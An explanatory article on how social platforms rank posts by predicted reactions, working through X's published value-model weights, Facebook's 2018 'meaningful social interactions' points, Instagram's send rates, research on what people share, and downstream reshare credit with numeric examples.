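# Shares, comment sentiment and audience demographics as signals for ranking online content

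## How reactions become a ranking

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects, filters and personalises content for each user of a platform. Social networks, video and music services, news aggregators and online shops all run them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is useful for news, for example, because people cannot search for an event they have not yet heard of. Content moderation is a separate process that removes posts that break a platform's rules, and the recommender chooses among the posts that remain.

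On most large social platforms, the recommender orders posts mainly by predicting whether each user will like, comment on, share or linger over them. It can also use the tone of a post's comments and the make-up of the audience that reacts to it. A ranking signal is any quantity, measured or predicted, that the system uses to order items. A signal is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something nobody can measure directly, such as how good a post is for its reader. The order matters a great deal because people see so few posts. The average user of X sees only 20 to 30 a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, while the system has thousands to pick from.

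### One request to the feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its For You feed, the app's default screen, which makes its system convenient to follow step by step. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the parts X kept private include the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post might break the rules.

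When a user opens the app, the system first loads her recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, mostly from two sources that X (2026) describes in its code documentation. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. Phoenix searches posts from the rest of the platform using two neural networks. One turns the user and her history into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns every post into a vector of the same length. Phoenix retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest dot product with hers (the sum obtained by multiplying the two lists number by number).

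Engineers have to train such a pair of networks to produce large products for the right posts. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (Wang, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a user paired with an item she clicked is a positive example and a user paired with a random item is a negative one. Wang, who writes for engineers and from industry experience, adds that a modern system may run more than twenty retrieval models side by side, compared with X's two main sources. Together, these models return about 5,000 items. A light "pre-ranking" model then reduces that number, using about a tenth of the computation per item that the full ranking model needs.

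A post that retrieval misses will not appear in the feed, however well it would have scored. Past reactions therefore shape the feed before ranking starts. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced a retrieval model for X, trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* cautions that an outrageous claim or a suspenseful story may hold readers as well as a useful explanation does.

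Filters then drop duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word she has muted. The remaining posts go to the ranking model, and another filter then removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted guide to X's August 2026 code, reports that the process starts with a few thousand candidates, the ranker selects 50, and the user gets 35. The extra 15 allow for posts removed after ranking.

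### From predictions to one score

X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models. It uses the user's history to predict how likely they are to take each of a list of actions in response to a candidate post. X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, expanding a photo, dwelling on the post and following its author. Four of the fifteen are unfavourable: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A predicted P(like) of 0.20 means that about one in five such pairings of user and post should end in a like. The model evaluates each candidate separately, so a post's probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

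These models learn from the platform's own logs. Wang describes engineers retraining them at least once a day, for instance at midnight, on the previous 24 hours of clicks, other reactions and impressions (each a single showing of an item to one user).

A user cannot scroll through fifteen separate rankings, so the system has to reduce the probabilities to one number. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products:

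score = Σ (weight × P(reaction))

The sum includes every reaction the model predicts. Unfavourable reactions have negative weights, so a likely block or report lowers the score. This formula is the value model, which engineers also call a utility function or value function. The prediction model learns the probabilities from data, whereas in X's system the weights are settings in a configuration file.

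Suppose a user has two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photo and a link to a contentious news story. The system predicts only three reactions, and each has a weight of 1.

| Candidate | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.212 |
| Contentious news link | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.100 |

With all weights equal to 1, the photo ranks first, scoring 0.212 to the link's 0.100. The score is then the number of reactions the platform should expect from showing her the post once. The link is three times as likely as the photo to draw a comment from her and ten times as likely to draw a share, but both reactions are so rare that they add little to the score compared with likes. Equal weights are therefore far from neutral, because the most common reaction determines the ranking. Platforms set very unequal weights, and the order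 of these two posts depends on them.

X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of people who already have. Two users can therefore get quite different scores for the same post at the same moment. When X released its working weights in August 2026, people began to treat them as exchange rates between actual likes and actual reports. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press account of the release, that X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

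After the sum, X lowers the score of each additional post by an author who already has one in the pool. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. If the friend in the example had posted three photos with identical predictions, they would score 0.212, 0.133 and 0.093, and the news link would rank above the third. This assumes the link is an original post from an account our user follows. Posts from other accounts keep only 75% of their score, which would put the link at 0.075, below all three photos. X then spaces out similar posts and finally sorts them all from the highest score to the lowest.

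### What a company maximises

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out a vocabulary for distinctions that people who build feeds make but that arguments about feeds often blur. The paper came out of a daylong workshop where 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute (with former employees of an eighth platform) discussed 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted. For each proposition, it records what participants reported and what public evidence exists. The paper gives a rare view from inside the industry, but several of its authors worked at platforms, and outsiders have no data to check the findings that rest only on a participant's report.

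Engagement here means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent on it. Negative reactions such as downvotes also count. A quality metric is a score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good or bad direction, such as a spam or toxicity score. Paid raters, classifiers and hand-written rules all produce such scores. In an item-level survey, the platform asks a small random sample of users about a specific item, for instance whether it was worth their time. By contrast, people who like and comment select themselves, and a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement.

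A user control is a setting that changes what the user will see later, such as following, blocking, muting or "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues leave the like button out of this group because other people can see a like and it does not directly set what the feed shows. The distinction is blurred in practice, since X's model predicts blocks and mutes just as it predicts likes. Retention is whether a user keeps coming back, so it describes the user rather than the item. Platforms measure it by daily or monthly active users, or by the number of sessions.

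Cunningham and colleagues list four senses in which a platform can "maximise" any of these, ordered from the top of the company down to the code.

| Level | What the company tries to raise | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Headline figures for the company or a whole team | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking content |
| Team goal against a holdout | The gap, usually over 6 to 12 months, between users who received a team's changes and a holdout, a group kept without them | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
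| Launch test | The gap between two groups in an experiment of one or two weeks, which informs the decision to release a feature | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value model | The score of one item for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The claim that a company maximises engagement may be true of the bottom row but not the top one. In Wang's account of industry practice, for example, engineers keep looking for new reactions to predict and add each one to the value model. But when deciding whether to launch a change, they look first at daily active users and retention, and disregard click and engagement rates unless the change lowers those rates sharply.

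Even retention can be a misleading target. A common measure, LT7, is the average number of days that users active on a given day log in during the seven days starting that day. If 100 people are active today, of whom 50 come every day and 50 will not return this week, LT7 is 4. If the 50 occasional visitors leave for good, LT7 rises to 7 even though the audience has halved. Wang therefore counts a rise in LT7 as an improvement only if the number of daily active users does not fall.

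### Why platforms rank by engagement

Retention is hard to include in the value model, even if companies ultimately want people to return, because it shows up over weeks and one post among hundreds has almost no detectable effect on it. A like arrives within seconds and is tied to one user and one item, which makes it ideal training data. Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs handle long-term outcomes poorly, even at subscription services, whose income depends on those outcomes.

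Engineers can try to find the weights that would maximise retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do it. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can test only a few of the possible combinations. Data from ordinary use give more precise but biased estimates, because people who comment a lot may also return a lot for reasons unrelated to the comments. Platforms therefore rely partly on judgement when they choose weights.

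There is reasonable evidence that this kind of ranking brings people back. The natural comparison is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the time these users spent on Facebook had fallen by 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) uses leaked documents to describe what appears to be the same test. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) adds that users hid 50% more posts and scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, seeing more advertisements on the way, which raised Facebook's revenue. The longer scrolling seems at odds with the fall in time spent. Users may have scrolled further through the feed but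 spent less time on the rest of Facebook, though this is a guess. I think the revenue result counts against the usual explanation that engagement ranking is a way to sell more advertising, because the unranked feed sold more, at least over a few days.

Twitter's evidence covers a much longer period. Starting in 2016, the company kept a group of users on a chronological feed, and Bandy and Lazovich reported in a 2022 paper that these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day than other users. The figure isn't directly comparable with Facebook's 3%, because it measures posts shown after years rather than time spent after days. Other platforms at the workshop described their own long-running holdouts, in which time spent and retention were substantially lower. A 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found less time spent.

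None of these tests isolates the effect of predicted engagement. The ranked feeds were the companies' full production systems, which also contained quality terms and much else. In Facebook's 2018 test, users on the semi-chronological feed saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. The Facebook researcher explained that the normal feed heavily demotes such posts because users complain about their quality. Some of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore come from demotions of this kind. The chronological feeds also usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. Finally, the experiments measured only viewers, so they leave out the effects of ranking on the people who write the posts.

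So people use a platform more when its feed is built largely on predicted reactions than when it is sorted by time. This finding is about how much people use the platform, not about the posts they see. Our user might comment on the contentious link because it infuriated her, then wish she had never seen it. Or she might be delighted with it and share it, even though the story is false. The first case concerns user value, which is how glad a person is, on reflection, to have been shown an item. The second concerns informational quality, which is how accurate and reliable an item or its source is, whatever the viewer thinks of it. Does engagement track either of them?

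## Which reactions count, and for how much

A user may like a post, argue in the comments, or send its link to her sister. All of these are engagement, and the weights in the value model determine how far each one moves the post up her feed. Whether engagement tracks user value or informational quality therefore depends partly on the weights. Most platforms keep their weights secret, but Facebook's were leaked, and Twitter published its weights in 2023 and again, as X, in 2026.

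### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, when engagement was declining, Facebook redesigned its news feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (Cho, 2022) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the scoring, which came from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction, reshare without text or reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the interaction was between friends, members of the same group or strangers.

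We can now score the two example posts again, with a weight of 1 for a like and 30 for a comment or a share:

Friend's photo: 0.20 + (30 × 0.01) + (30 × 0.002) = 0.56

Contentious news link: 0.05 + (30 × 0.03) + (30 × 0.02) = 1.55

The link now scores well above the photo, although the predictions about our user haven't changed. Likes supplied 94% of the photo's score under equal weights, and now they supply about a third. The link moves ahead once comments and shares count about four times as much as likes, well below the 30 times used here.

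The multipliers for closeness could reverse the result again. If all the interactions on the photo were between friends and all those on the link were between strangers, the photo would score higher if the multiplier for friends were more than about 2.8 times the one for strangers.

Facebook built this system in little over a month. Compared with a holdout group, 0.5% more users with the new ranking were at the top level of satisfaction, a small gain for a change of this size, and there was no difference in well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom shift such measures enough for a typical experiment to detect, so the lack of a difference in well-being is hard to interpret. Still, Facebook had little reason from these tests to think that an interaction worth 30 points meant much more to people than one worth 1.

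Facebook later changed the points, for instance by cutting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. By then, publishers and political parties had changed what they posted. In 2021 Facebook also stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, according to an internal statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. If our news link counted as political, this rule would cut its score from 1.55 to 0.05, and the photo would rank first again. Two other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had also modified their rankings for political and health content.

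### Twitter's weights of 2023

Twitter released much of its recommendation code at the end of March 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, complained in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that the code lacked key parameters. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, found the weights in an accompanying readme file.

Reports disagree about the weight that file gave a reply because Twitter soon changed it. CSMaP describes the first version, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* both list the revised weights, which are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply is therefore worth 27 retweets in the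 first version and 27 likes in the revised one.

The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Social Media Today noted that X's documentation still listed that figure after the company changed its name. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, lists −74 for negative feedback (asking to see less of something, or blocking or muting the author) and −369 for a report.

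With the revised weights for likes, replies and retweets alone, the news link scores 0.45 and the photo 0.237. But a friend is likely to answer our user's comment, and a news outlet is not. If the outlet never answers, the photo ranks higher once the friend responds to more than about 28% of her comments, because the score adds 75 times the predicted probability of such an exchange. The weights in Twitter's file therefore rewarded closeness only through the author's expected response, whereas Facebook's multipliers rewarded it directly.

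### X's weights of 2026

X has since replaced that ranking system. It released the new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's engineers had removed the hand-engineered features, which are inputs that people design and choose, and used the transformer to predict each user's next action from their history. The code showed which reactions had positive weights and which had negative ones, but not how large the weights were.

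PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* argues that such a system can demote a kind of post without any rule against it. A reader who follows a link out of X is no longer there to like the post, so the model learns to predict fewer likes for posts with links. Our news link would then score lower even though none of the weights penalize links.

According to Antipov, X added a configuration file containing its working weights on 13 August 2026. Business Standard also reported that the release included the parameters used to weigh different signals. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives the fullest table of the weights, and its main figures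 agree with those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 (revised file) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply the author then engages with | 75 | no separate weight listed |
| Quote | none listed | 5 |
| Share by direct message | none listed | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | none listed | 20 |
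| Other sharing ("native" share) | none listed | 2 |
| Following the author | none listed | 4 |
| Profile click (in 2023, a "good" one) | 12 | 0 |
| "Not interested" | −74, together with blocks and mutes | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | see above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | see above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X kept the old weights for likes and reposts but cut the weight of a reply from 27 times that of a like to ten times. It also distinguishes five ways of sharing a post, and gives copying the link 20 times the weight of a public repost.

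The weights in the table reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it, according to a comment in X's code. People rarely copy links, for example, so the predicted probability is tiny and would hardly affect the score without a large weight. This partly explains why a block has little more than half the negative weight of a mute, though it is surely a stronger rejection of an author.

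In an invented example, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score. A 0.1% chance of a copied link adds slightly less, 0.020, even though a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. A 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.0234, which almost cancels the like.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X also weights the time a user is predicted to spend on a post, at 0.004 per second, but gives no weight to the prediction that the user will dwell on it at all. At that rate, 125 predicted seconds add as much to the post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

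X also favours close connections. If two users follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when ranking one's original posts for the other. This helps only when the model predicts a reply, so a friend's post that our user would enjoy without replying gains very little. The change considerably affects the scores of our two posts, shown below. For these scores, we count a comment as a reply and a share as a repost, and leave out the other reactions and any later adjustments.

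| Weights | Friend's photo | News link |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| Facebook, 2018 (30 for comments and shares) | 0.560 | 1.550 |
| Twitter, 2023 (without the author's response) | 0.237 | 0.450 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.152 | 0.195 |
| X, August 2026, if she and her friend follow each other | 0.302 | 0.195 |

So the same three predictions rank the link first under three of these value models and the photo first under two. The "share" in the example is also ambiguous, because X now counts several kinds. If it meant copying the link, the news story would outrank even a mutual friend's post, by 0.575 to 0.340.

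After adding up the weighted predictions, X makes two adjustments that affect how much the weights count. If the unfavourable predictions outweigh the favourable ones, even slightly, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive balance. X also reserves a route into the feed for new posts with few impressions. In August, this could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

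*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which describes the code as of December 2026, reports that some of the weights have already changed. Mick, the X user who wrote it, reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, and the figures are one person's reading. By his account, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 and that of a click had fallen from 0.4 to 0.274, while a click followed by at least ten seconds of reading added a further 0.385. Copying a link still had a weight of 20, and the weights for mutes, blocks and reports had not changed. The place reserved for new posts was open to accounts with up to 50,000 followers. Early likes helped to decide which post got it, although the main formula does not use likes that people have already given.

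Mick also reports labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, the ranking ignores the corresponding prediction for a labelled post, so a post that solicits replies gains nothing from the replies it is likely to get. One switch for this is missing from the public code, and Mick could only guess that it was on. Another rule, present in the code but switched off, would cut the score of posts from strangers by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual, a pattern X calls "negativity". Reposts would still add to a post's weighted sum under that rule, but too many relative to likes would trigger the cut.

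Sources give different counts of X's predictions. X's documentation of May 2026 lists 15, PPC Land found 19 in the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 in August, and Mick counts 31 in December. The code changed between these readings, and the total also depends on whether one includes predictions with a weight of zero, such as bookmarks.

An outsider could not reconstruct the feed even with a complete list of weights. The weights show how X combines its predictions, but the training data largely determines what those predictions are. The Knight First Amendment Institute stresses that data matters much more than code. Two models with different algorithms but the same training data will generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data.

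### What other companies disclose

No other large platform has published anything as detailed. Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that Facebook's feed first gathers the posts a user could see from her friends, groups and pages, then uses thousands of signals to predict which will interest her most. Some signals are things she has done openly, such as liking or sharing a post, commenting on a page or joining a group. Facebook infers others from her activity. Meta gives no equivalent of the leaked 2018 point values, so outsiders cannot work out how the two example posts would rank on Facebook today.

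YouTube and LinkedIn have described signals that go beyond reactions. Cunningham and colleagues, citing YouTube's own statements, report that the company trains a model on survey answers to predict how every user would answer. LinkedIn ranks posts partly by whether it predicts they share "knowledge and advice". A platform may use such predictions and still base most of a post's score on engagement, so without the weights, readers can tell little from these descriptions about the balance between the two.

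### How platforms choose the weights

Twitter's documentation, which *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes, describes a simple starting point. Engineers first set the weights so that each predicted reaction would contribute about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. To make contributions equal, one divides by the average probability of each reaction:

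weight = 1 / average P(reaction)

A reaction that is ten times rarer than another gets ten times the weight, so a post's score depends on how much more likely than usual each reaction is. A post with twice the usual chance of a comment gains as much as one with twice the usual chance of a like.

Weighting each reaction by the inverse of its average probability also favours some posts over others. If the photo and the link were the only posts on the platform, the average probabilities would be 0.125 for a like, 0.02 for a comment and 0.011 for a share, which gives weights of 8, 50 and about 91. The link would score 3.72 and the photo 2.28, because the link is above average on two reactions and the photo on only one. If the engineers had split likes into three kinds and left sharing as one, the photo would have had more ways to score. The choice of which reactions to predict therefore already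 affects which posts the platform promotes.

Platforms then adjust the weights to suit their metrics, of which retention is usually the most important. Practitioners convened by Cunningham and colleagues had noticed some patterns in which reactions deserve more weight when the aim is to bring people back. Longer engagement is more informative than a record that somebody saw a post. Reactions that take effort count for more, so a long comment counts for more than a short one, and a repost with text for more than a plain repost. Reactions that show a clear intention, such as following an author or saving a post, also count for more.

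The published weights mostly fit the pattern that reactions requiring more effort count for more. Facebook gave a plain reshare 5 points and a significant one 30, and X gives a repost 1 and a quote 5. X also rewards the number of seconds a user dwells on a post, rather than whether the user dwelled at all. Bookmarks are an exception. The workshop participants considered them valuable, but X gave them no weight in December 2026. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because effortful reactions are usually rare, and the equal-contribution rule would give a rare reaction a large weight even if it did nothing for retention.

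Companies can also raise the weight of a new kind of reaction to promote the feature, since posts that attract it then reach more people, who see others using it. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions worldwide in 2016, it counted each one as five likes, perhaps partly for this reason. Cho, who reports the weight, does not say why Facebook chose it.

Experiments can cover only a few of the combinations of weights that might maximise retention. Fifteen weights with three settings each give more than 14 million combinations. A full ranking system often has hundreds of additional terms, or weights that change with the context, as Facebook's did for political posts. The best weight for a comment may also depend on the weight of a share, so engineers cannot safely tune them one at a time.

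The bias in data from ordinary use is hard to remove. Engineers can compare a user with herself on other days, which removes the effect of stable differences between people. But someone with a free evening may write more comments and also open the app more often that week, so the comments would still seem to have brought her back even if they hadn't.

Random assignment accounts for differences between users, such as how many free evenings they have, but a launch test may end too early to show long-run effects. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely by clicks and began combining clicks with watch time. According to the company's account in Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube would have rejected the change if it had relied on a brief launch test that counted clicks.

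X's revisions since August look more like cautious tuning than the solution of an equation. In Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" rose by exactly 10% twice, from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September and then to −52.272 in mid-October. It reached −53.07 in November and rose another 5% to −55.72 in December. The weight of a like rose faster over the same months, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

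## What a share tells the system

X gives a copied link 20 times the weight of a public repost, although a user could do either with the same news story. Weighting shares heavily helps a platform find good posts only if people mostly share things that are true or that others would be glad to see. They often do, but they also share posts to mock them or to warn friends about them, and the platform counts those shares too.

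How a user shares a post gives some clue to why. A public repost shows the post to the user's followers with nothing added, so they will usually take it as approval. The user may also repost it to show which side she is on. A quote adds the user's own words, which can reverse the meaning. X's value model adds the same amount to a post's score for a predicted quote whether the user would praise the post or ridicule it, so a post that people love to ridicule can rise in the feed.

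A user who shares something by private message usually sends it to one person or a small group. She has no public to impress, so she probably has the recipient in mind. She might be sending her sister a recipe or a joke they will both get, but she might equally be warning her about a scam. A copied link is harder to interpret because the platform sees that she copied it but usually not where she pasted it, which could be a family chat on another app, a work email or her own notes.

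Instagram also treats sharing inside and outside the app as different reactions. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description updated in November 2025, lists one prediction for whether a viewer will reshare a reel (a short video) and another for whether she will share it off Instagram. The inputs to the second include how often she has shared posts externally and how often other people have shared this reel externally. All the inputs Meta lists for the two predictions concern past behaviour, not what people wrote when they shared the reel or why they shared it.

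### Private sends and the share rate

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has repeatedly told creators that private sends matter. In a video covered by Search Engine Journal's *Instagram Algorithm Shift*, he named "sends per reach" as one of the most important ranking signals. It is the proportion of viewers who send a photo or video to a friend in a direct message. His examples were a reel funny enough to send to a brother or sister and a soccer highlight you send to another fan.

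His account of how much sends matter has varied. Social Media Today reported that, when asked how to reach more people, he ranked send rates above watch time and above counts of likes and comments. In his advice for 2025, he listed watch time, likes and sends as the top three signals, without putting sends first. He added that likes matter slightly more for posts from accounts the viewer follows, and sends slightly more for posts from other accounts. Social Media Today noted that comments were missing from the list.

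Mosseri called sends "a great proxy" for the kind of connection between friends that Instagram wants to encourage. He also said that, in his experience, sends per reach correlate more strongly with a post's overall reach than anything else does. That correlation is weak evidence that sends identify good posts, because if Instagram's ranking favours posts that people are likely to send, those posts will reach more people whether or not they are good.

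Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, confirms that Instagram predicts how likely each viewer is to send a post in a direct message. One input is whether the post is informative. Meta gives news, product reviews, tutorials and how-tos as examples, which fits the idea that people send posts a particular friend can use. Meta doesn't publish the weight of a predicted send, so outsiders have only Mosseri's word for its importance.

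Mosseri also said rates matter more than counts. The share rate is the number of times people shared an item divided by the number of times the platform showed it. Suppose Instagram shows one reel 10,000 times and people share it 200 times, while another gets 5,000 shares from a million showings. The second has 25 times as many shares, but its share rate is 0.5%, compared with 2% for the first. Ranking by count would favour posts that have already had a lot of exposure, and using the rate removes much of this advantage.

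The share rate depends on whether shares are divided by reach, which counts people, or by impressions, which count showings. If 1,000 people see a reel a total of 1,600 times and 40 of them send it to a friend, the rate is 4% of reach but 2.5% of impressions. A reel that people rewatch will therefore look worse when shares are measured per impression. Mosseri has used both denominators. Social Media Today reported that "shares per impression" was the most important factor in reach.

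Share rates are also unreliable for new posts. If a typical viewer has a 3% chance of sending a reel, about one in eight groups of 20 viewers will produce two or more sends, which makes the rate look like at least 10%. And the rate depends on who saw the post. A niche joke shown only to fans may have a higher share rate than a useful safety notice shown to everyone, so dividing shares by showings does not make the two comparable.

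### What people pass on

Several studies have looked for language that predicts sharing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel, which found that a Twitter message was 12% more likely to be shared for each additional moral-emotional word. Moral-emotional words, such as "shame", express both a feeling and a moral judgement. If the association compounds, three extra words correspond to about 40% more shares (1.12³ ≈ 1.40).

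Whom a post is about may matter more for sharing than whether its language is negative or moral-emotional. In a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that people shared posts about the political out-group (the opposing side) about twice as often as posts about their own side. Out-group language was about 4.8 times as strongly associated with sharing as negative language, and 6.7 times as strongly as moral-emotional language. Mercadante, Tracy and Götz compared many types of language in US senators' tweets from 2022. Words about the political out-group were again among the strongest correlates of shares and favourites, along with words expressing negative emotion or moral outrage and words about power or greed.

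All three findings are correlations. A senator may use more moral language on the day of an abortion vote, when people would share almost any post about the vote, whatever its wording. Adding the word "shame" to a post about road repairs might not increase its shares.

The ranking itself may also raise share counts. Researchers who collect public posts can usually count how often a post was shared but not how often it was shown, so they can't calculate the share rate. If a platform predicts that people will share attacks on the other side and therefore shows those attacks to twice as many people, the attacks will get twice as many shares even if each viewer is no more likely to share them. The platform will then train its next model on those shares. A study of share counts cannot separate readers' preference for such posts from the extra exposure.

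People share things they would not judge accurate, or have not judged at all. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. People had not clicked on around 75% of the links they forwarded. Some may have read the story elsewhere, but most of these shares probably reflect a reaction to the headline and preview. A platform that treats each one as a recommendation from someone who had read the story is therefore mistaken.

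Users shared content without clicking more often when it was politically extreme or matched their own politics, and partisans did this more than politically neutral users. A user who sees a headline that confirms what she already thinks of a politician may feel no need to open the article.

Dislike of the other political side may not be a major cause of false news sharing, although earlier, mostly observational studies linked the two. In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026) made participants feel warmer towards opposing partisans, relative to members of their own party, then measured their intentions to share true and false news. The warmer feelings had no measurable effect on either, or on the difference between them. If hostility were a major cause of false sharing, the warmer feelings should have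 reduced it. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would share, and it did not test whether hostility leads people to share attacks on the other side, which can be accurate.

### Downstream value and long chains

So far, we have counted a predicted share only as one of our user's own reactions. A platform can also count the engagement that follows. If she shares the news link, her friends may comment on it, and some may share it again. When the system ranks a post for her, it can give the post credit for the engagement it predicts the post's reshares will bring from other people. This credit is called downstream value.

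We can work out a simple version for our two example posts. With all weights equal to 1, the photo scores 0.212 and the link 0.100. Suppose that each share puts the post in front of 40 more people, who react at the same rates as our user. Each showing of the link then leads to 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 further showings, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. Each showing of the photo leads to only 0.002 × 40 = 0.08. If v is the value of one showing and r is the number of further showings it leads to, the total is

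v + rv + r²v + r³v + … = v / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. The table shows how the scores grow as the system counts more of the chain.

| Engagement counted | Friend's photo | News link |
|---|---|---|
| Our user's own reactions | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| Plus people who see her share | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| Plus people who see a share of her share | 0.230 | 0.244 |
| The whole chain | 0.230 | 0.500 |

The photo stays ahead if the system counts only our user and the people who see her share. The link overtakes it once the system also counts shares of shares, and over the whole chain the link scores more than twice as much as the photo. Nearly two-thirds of the link's total comes from people at least two shares away from our user. She would see the link above her friend's photo largely because of how strangers might react to it.

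Small differences in how likely people are to share a post also become large differences in its score. Raising the link's share probability from 0.020 to 0.022 adds 2% to its direct score but 70% to its score over the whole chain, from 0.50 to 0.85. A prediction error of that size would have the same effect. The calculation exaggerates the effect because audiences overlap and people further along a chain are often less interested. Facebook has also not published the formula it used. But any system that credits later shares will favour posts that people keep passing on.

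A deep reshare is a share several steps removed from the person who first posted the item. A user may know whether her friend is a reliable source on local politics, but she can't judge a stranger five shares back. Someone also has to choose to pass a post on at every step, so the posts that get furthest tend to be the ones people are unusually likely to share, whether or not they are accurate.

Several platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that, in their own data, posts that were shared more tended to score lower on quality, especially posts with deep share chains or high predicted downstream engagement. They gave no public figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

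*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023, updated 2025) summarises a study of how posts spread on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers reconstructed each post and its reshares as a branching tree. They reported on the 12.1 million posts that US users had shared at least 100 times, which were 1.2% of all shared posts. About 114,000 of these posts carried a misinformation label.

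The trees with that label were deeper on average than the others, but they gathered fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly. This contrasts with earlier research, which found that false stories spread fast. A system that counted only the first round of shares would miss much of this spread, while one that credited the whole chain would reward it.

Depth is still a crude warning sign. Fact-checkers had rated roughly 1% of the 12.1 million trees and marked only about 2,000 as true, and they choose suspicious posts to check. Many accurate posts may have spread just as deeply without anyone checking them.

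Facebook tried to reduce the influence of these chains. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to Congress. One is "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", a 2020 launch note for a change to the ranking of political and health posts. Another, "Max Reshare Depth Experiment", gives the results of a test of how reshares counted towards Facebook's measure of meaningful interactions. Its title suggests a limit on depth, and in our example a limit of one share would keep the photo first.

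In 2021, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. This affected accurate posts as well as false ones, so a careful investigation that people wanted to share lost the same credit as a rumour.

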